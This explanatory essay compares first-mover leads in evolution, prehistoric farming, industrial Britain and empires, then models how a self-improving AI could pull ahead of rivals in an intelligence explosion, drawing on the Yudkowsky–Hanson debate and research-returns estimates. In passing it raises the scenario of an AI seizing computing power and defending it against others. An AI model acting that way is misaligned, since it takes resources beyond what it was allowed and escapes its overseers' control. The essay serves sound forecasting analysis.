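The bacteria themselves created at least some of the new niches. In one population, the leading lineage, which is good at using glucose, releases by-products that a second lineage is better at living on. The second lineage does well while it is rare, because there is plenty for it to eat, and less well once it is common.

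The most famous change came after about 31,000 generations, when bacteria in one population began to eat citrate. This chemical had always been in the liquid, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it as food when oxygen is present. The population then grew several times larger. None of the other eleven populations had gained the ability to eat citrate. In a market, this would count as a breakthrough product with no close rival.

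The citrate eaters became the great majority, but bacteria that could not eat citrate survived as a small minority for more than 10,000 generations before disappearing. This minority lived on glucose and on substances the citrate eaters released.

Caroline Turner and colleagues (2015) concluded that a laboratory accident had probably caused the minority's extinction. They thawed two frozen samples from before the extinction and let 20 copies of each evolve again. The minority survived in all 40 copies, and it could even re-enter the later population from which it had vanished. Without the frozen samples, researchers would have had good reason to conclude that the citrate eaters had outcompeted it.

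### When the dominant group disappears

Fossils show turnover on a much larger scale. Mammals and dinosaurs both appeared more than 200 million years ago, but nearly all large land animals were soon dinosaurs. The largest mammals known from the following 135 million years were about the size of a badger. Then, 66 million years ago, an asteroid struck what is now Mexico, and every dinosaur except some birds died out. Some mammals eventually evolved to weigh several tonnes.

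Mammals most likely stayed small for so long because of a priority effect, in which large dinosaurs left no room for large mammals until a disaster removed the dinosaurs. Mammals had not gradually outcompeted them during that time. Dinosaurs had also benefited from an earlier mass extinction, about 201 million years ago. Before it, relatives of today's crocodiles were among the main large land animals, and dinosaurs spread into many of their places afterwards.

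The explanation is hard to test because we can't observe what would have happened without the asteroid, and some palaeontologists think dinosaurs were already in decline. Even so, a group can lead for a very long time and then lose its place for reasons that have little to do with how well it competes in ordinary conditions. The loss may also be only partial. Birds, the surviving dinosaurs, now have more species than mammals, though they fill few of the ecological roles that large dinosaurs once held.

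### Genes and designs

Competition in biology and competition in technology differ most in what a loser can copy from its rival. *P. caudatum* could not acquire the genes of *P. aurelia*, the rival that was eating its food. Animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, so a useful trait in one lineage stays there unless another lineage evolves something similar. A typewriter maker, however, could switch to the QWERTY keyboard and stay in business.

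Hanson argued that when information leaks, competitors copy the best design and become more equal. He used this to explain why the first life forms gained far more than the first to farm or industrialize. He also noted that rivals may all survive if each can adapt to a different niche. Yudkowsky agreed that several actors can use a good design unless patents prevent it, but he thought an AI that seized computing power might be able to defend it against other AIs.

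Evolutionary advantages can spread to rivals, as designs can, but mainly through microbes and between close relatives. Bacteria of different species often exchange genes, including genes that protect them against antibiotics. Complex cells, such as those of animals and plants, acquired their mitochondria, which supply most of their energy, by taking in a bacterium. Interbreeding with Denisovans gave people in Tibet a gene that helps them live at high altitude.

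Firms can also choose their niches, whereas a species can move into a new one only if suitable variants happen to arise and reproduce. Hardin suggested that a business threatened with exclusion can put out a slightly different product, which he compared to ecological differentiation. But a large rival can also choose to enter that firm's niche.

The competition equations suggest that the effect of copying depends on how strongly the rivals interfere with each other, so copying does not always work against the first mover. Suppose that a leader has a carrying capacity of 1,000 and a follower has 800, and that copying raises the follower's capacity to 950. In the table, the competition coefficient is the same in both directions.

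| Competition coefficient | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | the leader always wins | both persist, at about 694 and 360 |
| 1.1 | the leader always wins | whichever is established first wins |

Before the follower copies it, the leader wins because it is better, and it would win even if it arrived late. Once the follower has copied it, the leader's quality is no longer enough to secure the market. If the coefficient is 0.85, the follower gets a lasting share, but if it is 1.1, the leader keeps the whole market only because it arrived first. Grainger and her colleagues found the same pattern in nectar, where more evenly matched yeasts were more likely to exclude each other.

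In a market, different tastes and compatible products keep the coefficient low, while strong network effects between incompatible products raise it. A follower with a perfect copy can therefore win a lasting share if the copy works with the leader's product, but may win nothing if it has to start its own network.

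## Farming, industry and empires: how far the first movers got

A forager who sees a neighbour planting barley can plant some too, so human history shows what happens to a lead when rivals can copy it. According to Hanson, people have moved to much faster growth only a few times, and those who went first gained each time, but less than the pioneers before them.

*Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) reports that the foraging population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population about every 900 years, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years.

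In *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson measured the pioneers' gains mainly in descendants. At most a few thousand people gave rise to everyone alive today. The first farmers did less well, and he put their share of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali at 20 to 50 percent, with the rest descending from locals who learned to farm in time. The gain from industry looked smaller still. Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500, and he doubted that more than half of today's population descends from them. He put the gain at less than 2.5-fold, although growing from 18 percent to half would be 2.8-fold.

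### Why the gains might shrink

*Outside View of Singularity*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives three possible reasons why pioneers gained less on their rivals in each successive transition. One is that each doubling now takes fewer generations. With 25-year generations, the foraging population took 10,000 generations to double and the farming population took 36, while the industrial economy takes less than one. If pioneers have 1 percent more surviving children per generation than everyone else, and rivals need one doubling time to catch on, pioneering foragers would replace everyone long before their rivals caught on. Pioneering farmers would grow about 1.4-fold relative to their rivals, and pioneering industrialists by less than 1 percent. Hanson noted that this reason depends on the length of a generation, which could be much shorter for machines than for people.

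Information also leaks more than it used to, so an insight can spread without the people who had it first displacing everyone else. Finally, groups find it harder to displace one another when they need each other as suppliers and customers.

In Overcoming Bias' *A History Of Foom*, Hanson went further and attributed the jumps in growth themselves to better ways of sharing innovations. Humans copied one another's behaviour better than other animals did. Farmers spread innovations by trading seeds and livestock over long distances. The first burst of productivity in the industrial revolution came on farms, where amateur scientists ran small trials and reported the results through societies and journals. If he is right, whatever gave the pioneers their lead also helped others to copy them. But he is interpreting only three events, and historians explain all three in many other ways.

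In his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson lists fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. For example, the gap grows if competitors start with unequal resources, if past wins help them win again, if someone can easily seize and defend a valuable resource, or if competitors work for a long time before anyone compares the results. It also grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Adding competitors puts the best one further ahead of the average but closer to the runner-up.

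Other factors spread the winner's gains to other firms. Shared standards make leaked information easier to use, suppliers profit when their customers win, and firms that own parts of one another lose less when a rival wins. Legal barriers to sharing concentrate the gains. The remaining factors, which include network effects and separate niches, affect how much a given difference in quality matters. Buyers may care about quality a great deal or hardly at all, and antitrust law may stop the best competitor from winning too much.

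The list doesn't weight its factors, so it could explain almost any outcome after the fact. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor but was more interested in one he added, how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself.

### Whom the farmers replaced

Hanson made his estimate for farming before geneticists had sequenced large numbers of ancient genomes, which show far more replacement in Europe than he thought. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) puts the change in ancestry at 70 to 100 percent as descendants of farmers from western Anatolia, now in Turkey, spread between 6500 and 4000 BCE.

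Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues (2019), in *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*, found that the first farmers of central Anatolia were mostly descendants of local foragers. Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025), in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*, found the same in Tunisia, but people at some early farming sites in Morocco had mostly European ancestry. The most complete replacement of local people in the table came with the Bantu-speaking farmers who spread from western Africa. *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals* estimates how much of the ancestry of people in those two countries comes from these farmers.

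| Place | Ancestry from outside the area |
|---|---|
| Central Anatolia, first farmers | 10–20% |
| Doukanet el Khoutifa, Tunisia | about 8–24% |
| Wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse | about 50% |
| Kaf Taht el-Ghar, Morocco | about 80% |
| Most of Europe | 70–100% |
| Angola and Mozambique, modern samples | 97–99% |

Hanson's range of 20 to 50 percent is therefore too low for most of Europe and too high for central Anatolia. Results also vary within each expansion. Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues (2023), in *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa*, found that Bantu speakers took in substantial ancestry from local groups, and that the amount and source differed by region.

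The farmers who populated Europe came from Anatolia and were not the first to farm. Farming began in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land from the Levant to western Iran, as early as 10,000 to 9000 BCE, and reached central Anatolia by about 8300 BCE. Foragers in the Levant and in the Zagros Mountains became farmers themselves, so the earliest farmers did not displace their neighbours.

The speed at which farming spread is weak evidence of who was farming. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025, *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*) simulated farmers advancing into forager territory at the rate archaeologists have measured, about one kilometre a year. Varying how readily foragers learned to farm, within realistic limits, hardly changed the speed but greatly changed the ancestry of the resulting population. The simulations matched the DNA evidence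 only if fewer than 0.1 percent of farmers converted a forager each year.

Small amounts of mixing add up because the population at the frontier founds the next settlement. If farmers absorb 1 percent local ancestry at each of 20 steps, they keep 82 percent of their original ancestry. If they absorb 5 percent, they keep 36 percent. A little more copying or intermarriage would have left most of Europe's farmers with mainly forager ancestors.

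The farmers also had the advantage of numbers. In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) estimated that the farmers' effective population, a genetic measure of population size, was about five times that of the foragers, and that the two groups competed only weakly, with a coefficient of about 0.2 in the north-western part of the farmers' route. In the competition equations that Gause tested, a coefficient that low usually lets both sides survive. But if each farmer takes up 0.2 of the place a forager needs, five farmers for every forager are enough to fill the habitat. This is only a rough reading, because the study's simulation differs from Gause's equations.

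Foragers lasted longest where the farmers' methods worked badly. In the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, people went on fishing and hunting while doing some farming, and their communities took in women of farmer descent. Their ancestry remained about half forager for some 3,000 years longer than in most of Europe. Along the lower Dnipro in Ukraine, *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* finds that the same population persisted for 4,000 years, from before farming to the end of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers.

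Where farmers did replace foragers, later arrivals often replaced the farmers in turn. In Denmark, foragers held out for more than a thousand years after farming reached central Europe. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) found that farmers then replaced them abruptly about 5,900 years ago. About a thousand years later, immigrants with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced those farmers just as quickly. In Britain, newcomers from the lower Rhine and Meuse area replaced 90 to 100 percent of the earlier farmers' ancestry. The newcomers got 13 to 18 percent of their own ancestry from the wetland people, so a little of it came from foragers who had held out longest.

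The evidence fits Hanson's trend only loosely. According to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*, foragers contributed roughly 20 percent of the ancestry of Neolithic Europeans. That is about ten times the share that Neanderthals left in people outside Africa. But the extent to which farmers replaced foragers ranged from almost none to almost complete, so one average for the whole transition means little.

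### Britain's lead in industry

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and it had a clear lead in manufacturing for much of the nineteenth century. In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing output:

| Year | Britain | Germany | United States | Europe as a whole | China and India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2% | 3% | under 1% | 23% | 57% |
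| 1800 | 4% | 4% | 1% | 28% | 53% |
| 1860 | 20% | 5% | 7% | 53% | 28% |
| 1880 | 23% | 9% | 15% | 61% | 15% |
| 1900 | 19% | 13% | 24% | 62% | 8% |
| 1913 | 14% | 15% | 32% | over half | 5% |

The early figures, especially those for China and India, are educated guesses, but the order in which countries passed one another is fairly certain. The United States overtook Britain in manufacturing between 1880 and 1900, and Germany had overtaken it by 1913.

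Britain's share of all production, including farming and services, was never as large. Angus Maddison, another economic historian, put it at about 5 percent of the world total in 1820, 9 percent in 1870 and 8 percent in 1913.

Britain tried to keep its technology at home by restricting the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of much textile machinery until 1843. Neither restriction worked well. Samuel Slater, who had learned his trade in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. British investors later helped pay for American railways, so they shared in the growth of the country that was overtaking their own.

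Maddison's figures also give a rough estimate of λ, the rate at which a lead grows or shrinks in the gap equation. Output per person in Britain was 73 percent higher than in Germany in 1870 and 35 percent higher in 1913. That makes λ about −0.014 a year, so the gap was halving roughly every 49 years. Although Britain was still ahead in output per person in 1913, Germany's total output had just passed Britain's because Germany had about 40 percent more people.

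The United States had both advantages by then, with about twice Britain's population and slightly higher output per person. American steel producers passed the British in 1886, and German producers did so in 1893. The Thomas process, a British invention of the late 1870s, helped Germany because it made good steel from ore containing phosphorus. Germany had plenty of such ore in Lorraine, which it had taken from France in 1871.

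Britain's empire peaked after the country had lost its industrial lead. By the early 1920s the empire included about a quarter of the world's land and people, at least two decades after the United States had overtaken Britain in manufacturing. Colonies gave Britain raw materials and protected markets but did not restore its lead in industry.

### Britain's lead or Europe's

Whether the first mover lost its lead depends on whether we count Britain or Europe as a whole as the first mover. Between 1750 and 1900, Britain's share of world manufacturing rose and then began to fall, while Europe's rose from 23 to 62 percent. The combined share of China and India fell from 57 to 8 percent. Historians disagree about how much of India's decline was due to British policy and how much to cheap machine-made cloth.

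Hanson observed that Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more relative to everyone else. He attributed this to interdependence, treating Western Europe as the unit that industrialised. This is reasonable, but he chose the unit with hindsight. Golder and Tellis faced the same problem in defining markets.

The number of descendants is also a poor measure of what the pioneers of industry gained. Before industrialisation, people who could produce more food mostly had more children, so a count of descendants captures much of what farmers gained. In industrial countries, incomes rose far more and families eventually became smaller. Maddison estimated that average income in Western Europe, its overseas offshoots and Japan was about twice that of the rest of the world in 1820 and about seven times in 1998. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europe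 had gained more in economic output than in descendants, and one reader replied to his post that inequality in power was what mattered.

Part of the decline Hanson found comes from his choice of measure. Measured by descendants, industry gave its pioneers a smaller advantage than farming did, but measured by income, it produced one of the largest gaps in history. That gap is not permanent either. China now accounts for roughly 30 percent of world manufacturing, close to Bairoch's estimate of its share in 1750.

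### How long empires last

Hanson later qualified this on Overcoming Bias, writing that the advantage of moving early through a big transition had shrunk but inequality between groups at any one time had grown. Farming made cities and nations possible, and industry made very large firms possible. Among the largest nations, cities and firms, doubling the size threshold cuts the number of groups above it to about half. For genera, measured by number of species, and families, measured by number of people, it cuts the number to about a quarter. Very large groups have therefore become more common, so it matters more how long they stay on top.

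In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), the mathematician Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires. They lasted about 220 years on average, and the risk of collapse did not depend on an empire's age. At that average, an empire of any age has about a 63 percent chance of lasting another century and about a 10 percent chance of lasting another 500 years.

A constant risk is evidence against lock-in, since an empire that became more entrenched every year would become safer with age. In *Vulnerability of aging states* (2023), which covers hundreds of premodern states, Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk of ending rose steeply over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off. The studies disagree about young states, but neither found that old ones were safer. Both results depend on when historians decide that a state has ended. For example, the Roman Empire's end can be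 dated to 476, when the western half fell, or to 1453, when the eastern half did.

### What undoes dominance

Growth can weaken an empire because orders and armies must travel farther and the newest provinces are often the poorest and most rebellious. Historians call this *overextension*. It can happen even though a larger empire has less border to defend relative to its land, since doubling an empire's radius quadruples its land but only doubles its border. Paul Kennedy argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that leading states tend to keep commitments that their shrinking share of the world economy can no longer support. Britain's empire of the 1920s fits this description.

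Succession is a danger wherever power depends on one person. Alexander the Great conquered the Persian Empire in about a decade, but he died in 323 BCE without an heir able to rule, and his generals divided his conquests. The Mongol Empire broke into rival khanates after the death of its ruler Möngke in 1259. Firms can outlast a founder more easily because their owners can appoint a successor without a war.

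Rivals can also combine against a leader. A state with 30 percent of a region's military strength can beat any neighbour with 15 percent, but will probably lose to all of them together. Napoleon dominated most of continental Europe by 1812, then lost most of the army he took into Russia. In 1813 Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sweden and Britain fought him at the same time and won. Prussia had also copied some of his methods after he crushed its army in 1806, opening the officer corps to talent and training far more men.

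Coalitions don't always hold. In the third century BCE, six rival states in what is now China repeatedly allied against the kingdom of Qin. Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals, and between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered the six states one after another.

### Why China reunited and Europe did not

Qin's dynasty collapsed within 15 years of unification, but China was repeatedly one state again. New dynasties reunited it in 202 BCE, in 589 and in the tenth century. Conquerors from outside China did so twice, the Mongols in 1279 and the Manchus in the seventeenth century. Political competition in China was therefore winner-takes-all, but the winner changed: the position of emperor survived while the families holding it were replaced.

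No later power in Europe, including Charlemagne, the Habsburgs and Napoleon, came close to ruling as large a share of its people as Rome did. The historian Walter Scheidel estimates in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that the Roman Empire at its height ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people, while the largest later states ruled only about a fifth.

Scheidel gives several reasons. The kingdoms that succeeded Rome paid their soldiers in land, so rulers lost the tax income that would have supported large armies. The Church was a separate centre of power. Chinese states kept more of their ability to count and tax people, even during periods of division. China also bordered the steppe, and the threat from its mounted armies gave Chinese rulers a strong reason to combine their forces. Steppe armies also often conquered China. Most of Europe was farther from that threat.

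Other scholars put more weight on geography. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, a 2023 simulation of state formation, found that either the location of good farmland or barriers such as mountains were enough to produce one large state in China and many in Europe. This makes it harder to attribute Europe's division to decisions taken after Rome fell. Both explanations could be partly right, and there are only two main cases to compare.

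Political division may have made Europe less peaceful but helped it technologically. When the Ming court ended its ocean voyages in the fifteenth century, there was no rival Chinese state to continue them. When Portugal turned Columbus down, he went to Spain. Scheidel argues that this kind of competition made the industrial breakthrough possible. If he is right, Europe owed its lead partly to the fact that no single state dominated it.

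### Institutions that outlived their inventors

Some institutions spread almost everywhere while the people who started them gained little. People in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica invented writing independently, but most later societies copied an existing script or at least the idea of writing. Nearly all of today's alphabets go back to letters that Semitic-speaking people in or near Egypt adapted from hieroglyphs almost 4,000 years ago. The Phoenicians, Greeks and Romans passed versions on, and none of them could stop others from using the letters.

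Sometimes the idea alone is enough for others to catch up. Around 1820 Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, saw that marks on paper could represent speech and devised a script for his own language. Copying whole institutions takes more work. Japan sent officials abroad in the 1870s to study how Western countries governed themselves, then modelled its navy on Britain's and its army first on France's and later on Prussia's. Within about 35 years it had defeated Russia in a war.

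The nation state, which claims to rule on behalf of one people, spread mostly after 1800. The sociologists Andreas Wimmer and Yuval Feinstein traced 145 of today's states from 1816 in *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World* (2010). They found that a territory was more likely to become a nation state when neighbours, or other parts of the same empire, had already done so, but found no evidence that industrialisation made it more likely. Nationalists succeeded when a shift in power let them overthrow or take over the old regime, as happened across much of the British Empire after the Second World War.

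## How self-improvement would change a lead

Steam engines helped supply fuel for more steam engines by pumping water out of coal mines, but people still had to design each new engine. The British statistician I. J. Good considered a machine that could do the designing itself in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and the result an "intelligence explosion."

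I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines, but that depends on how much each machine can improve on the last. If the first improvement were 10 points and each later one were half the size of the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20 points.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated how fast feedback loops can grow with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Such a reaction dies out if each neutron leads, on average, to fewer than one new neutron. In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the neutrons that came out immediately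 had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop depends on both how long each round takes and how much it adds.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes of AI working on AI. In an *intelligence fizzle*, each gain in performance takes exponentially more work. If performance grows with the base-10 logarithm of work, an AI that puts 1,000 units of work into itself gains 3 units, and reinvesting those 3 raises the total to only 3.001. In an *intelligence combustion*, AIs gradually do more of the world's research and everyone's growth speeds up, but no single AI matters much. In an *intelligence explosion*, one AI quickly uses its gains to get more computers and better software, and leaves everyone else behind.

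### The 2008 debate

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson mainly debated whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky argued from the history of two processes that produce better designs. Natural selection produced human brains, and human brains produced farming, science and computers, but neither process redesigned itself. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, and have never been able to use their discoveries to make their neurons faster. An AI could use its discoveries to make equivalent improvements to itself, so he expected its growth to be far steeper than anything in human history.

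LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that a process good at improving other processes should either stall or explode when it starts to work on itself, and that progress at a human pace is extremely unlikely. It describes steady growth as a strange coincidence, because each round of improvement would have to make the next one easier by exactly as much as the growing difficulty makes it harder.

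Hanson asked what would convince an investor that an imaginary company called UberTool could succeed. UberTool plans to use its tools to improve its tools, and to keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Tools often improve one another, but these bursts of improvement usually end quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

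The nearest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. But its tools did not make it radically more productive at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without displacing anyone.

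Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team. He thought a tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. According to LessWrong's *Engelbart*, he accepted that the mouse raised productivity but thought it did little to help people raise it further. If a programmer spends 5 percent of the day moving around in documents, a tool that makes this instant saves that 5 percent, and improving the tool further saves no more time. The programmer's brain still does the rest of the work at the same speed.

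Engelbart's case is good evidence that a head start in tools is not enough, but it is weak evidence about a system that does all the research. The point about small insights applies better to such a system, because a developer with a few clever ideas would gain little if progress depends on thousands of minor ones.

A developer might be able to supply its own community of tool builders, though. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how large one could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text that models read and write) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks meant to take a person up to eight hours. That works out to the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. This assumes AI that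 matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's systems. Even then, millions of copies might duplicate one another's work, and they would not replace the outside users whom Hanson also thought good tools depend on.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano later argued for gradual change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky answered that past rates of progress reflect the speed of human thought. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. The number of transistors on a chip used to double about every year and a half, and he saw no reason why such minds should need that long for the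 next doubling.

If Christiano is right, one project is less likely to surprise the world, because others will see weaker versions of the technology first and can start to copy them. But growth that begins gradually can still widen the leader's advantage enormously.

### Why the leading country is not far ahead

Yudkowsky raised an objection to his own position. If knowledge compounds, the country with the most of it should pull further ahead every year, but the leading economies are not vastly ahead of the next ones. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out.

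For comparison, he pointed to places that had little contact with one another. Before Columbus, the Americas were far behind Europe in technology, and China, which was fairly isolated from Europe, was ahead at some times and behind at others. These examples fit his explanation, though the isolated regions also differed in crops, animals and population.

A self-improving AI may be able to pull away from its rivals only if its improvements stay private. Countries that trade pick up each other's methods, but an AI that rewrites its own software inside one company's computers might be more isolated. If its methods leaked as quickly as industrial know-how does, its rivals would improve too, however much each improvement sped up the next.

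### The same head start under accelerating growth

*Hyperbolic growth* is growth whose percentage rate rises with size. In its simplest form, the growth rate is proportional to the level Y already reached, and the level at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting level and k sets the speed. With k = 0.1, a system at level 1 grows by 10 percent a year and a system at level 10 grows by 100 percent a year. The table shows a leader that starts at 1.0 and a follower that starts at 0.9.

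| Year | Leader | Follower | Level lead | Years until the follower reaches the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 times | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 times | 1.1 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 times | 1.1 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 times | 1.1 |

The follower moves along the same curve as the leader, 1.1 years behind. Its growth takes off as well, but the leader has already passed 100 by the time the follower reaches it. If both had grown by a steady 10 percent a year, the leader would have stayed at 1.1 times the follower's level, and the time lead would have been almost the same, about 1.05 years. For the first few years, the two cases would look nearly identical.

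In the gap equation, λ is no longer constant. It starts at about +0.09 a year, reaches +0.7 in year 9 and is about +3.7 by year 9.9, far above the top of Sytsma's range (+0.50). A constant positive λ means milder acceleration, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level.

The formula gives the leader an infinite level in year 10, when the follower is at 9. No real system will reach an infinite level, so the formula can describe only part of the process.

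Before then, how much the leader can do with its level lead depends on its time lead. A year with a hundred times the original research ability might be enough to design a new generation of software, but probably not to build and equip a chip factory, because manufacturing and construction take years. The leader has 1.1 years of calendar time to finish whatever it wants to do before its rival has the same ability.

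Small differences in k can change the time lead. If the follower also has a 10 percent lower k, perhaps because it has fewer computers, its delay grows from 1.2 years at the start to more than 2.3. But if the follower's k is 0.12 instead of 0.10, it overtakes the leader after about five and a half years, when both are only a little above level 2, and its growth takes off first. With these starting levels, the follower wins if its k is more than 11 percent higher than the leader's. A better method can therefore outweigh a head start, as it did for later entrants in markets with strong vintage effects.

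Copying shortens the time lead, but the level lead may still grow. Suppose the follower can always match the leader's level from six months earlier. In year 9 the leader's level is then 1.5 times the follower's, compared with 2.1 times without copying, and in year 9.9 it is 6 times the follower's, compared with 12. To stay within a factor of two, the follower must copy faster and faster. A one-year delay is short enough when the leader is at 10, but when the leader is at 100, the delay can be no more than about five weeks. Mansfield found that the details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year, which would be far too slow at that point.

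The size of a lead in capability level, unlike that of a lead in time, also depends on the scale used to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a system's average time between mistakes, which could rise towards infinity while its accuracy approached 100 percent. An AI that fails once in a million tasks goes a thousand times as long between mistakes as one that fails once in a thousand, but their success rates are 99.9999 and 99.9 percent. Whether such a lead matters depends on the task.

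### When research speeds itself up

The hyperbolic formula assumes that more capable systems improve faster, but they may not. Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software and the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so each further improvement takes more research than the one before. Improvement speeds up only if the first effect is stronger than the second.

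Researchers measure the balance with the *returns to research effort*, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

Suppose the world has put 1,000 units of effort into AI software. Doubling that total takes another 1,000 units, and doubling it again takes 2,000. If r is 1, software becomes twice as good each time total effort doubles. After the first doubling, the AI workforce is therefore twice as productive and does the next 2,000 units in the time it took to do the previous 1,000.

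| r | Software quality after one doubling of effort | Time for the next doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 0.7 times as long |

Past data give a rough estimate of r. With the six-month doubling time for software that Sytsma borrowed from Eth and Davidson, r would be 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5, if cumulative research effort had been doubling every nine months over the same period, and about 0.7 if it had been doubling every four months. Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that, given the evidence on past progress, the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns.

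Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* builds on that work. Their model depends on the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They put r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

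Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Their 90 percent ranges were wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues calculated from the averages that, after full automation, the growth rate of software quality would rise by 31 percent with each doubling, so each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

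One of the averages behind this calculation looks doubtful, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers working at once would produce about 2.6 times as much progress. In models of research, the increase is usually less than twofold because people duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers produced only 1.4 times as much progress, and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three and a half years instead of a year and a half. An r above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate, but it does not determine how quickly.

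The data on r have other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors who had published papers in a field, which is a crude measure of work done. Computing power also grew quickly during the period, so some of the progress attributed to research may be due to bigger computers. In that case, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would make r higher.

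### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the supply of chips is fixed, a huge increase in the number of researchers could leave most of them waiting to run experiments. How much this would slow progress depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

Suppose research output depends on both labour and computing power, each at a level of 1 today. If they are poor substitutes, one possible formula is

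output = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/computing power)

In a model where computing power is fixed and labour substitutes poorly for it, ten times as much labour gives 1.8 times the output, and a million times as much gives just under twice the output. If labour substitutes more easily, and output is the square root of the product of labour and computing power, the same increases give 3.2 times and 1,000 times the output.

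In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether limited compute would stop software improvements alone from causing an intelligence explosion. The answer depended on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the limited data imply that software improvements alone cannot cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion.

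Nobody knows yet whether experiments must keep getting larger. Developers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and better research might improve these predictions. But some ideas work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains with little.

Who would benefit from self-improvement depends partly on whether experiments are the bottleneck. If they are, the developer with the most chips would gain the most, and a rival with a clever idea but few chips would fall behind. If careful thought can replace most experiments, a smaller developer with better methods could catch up.

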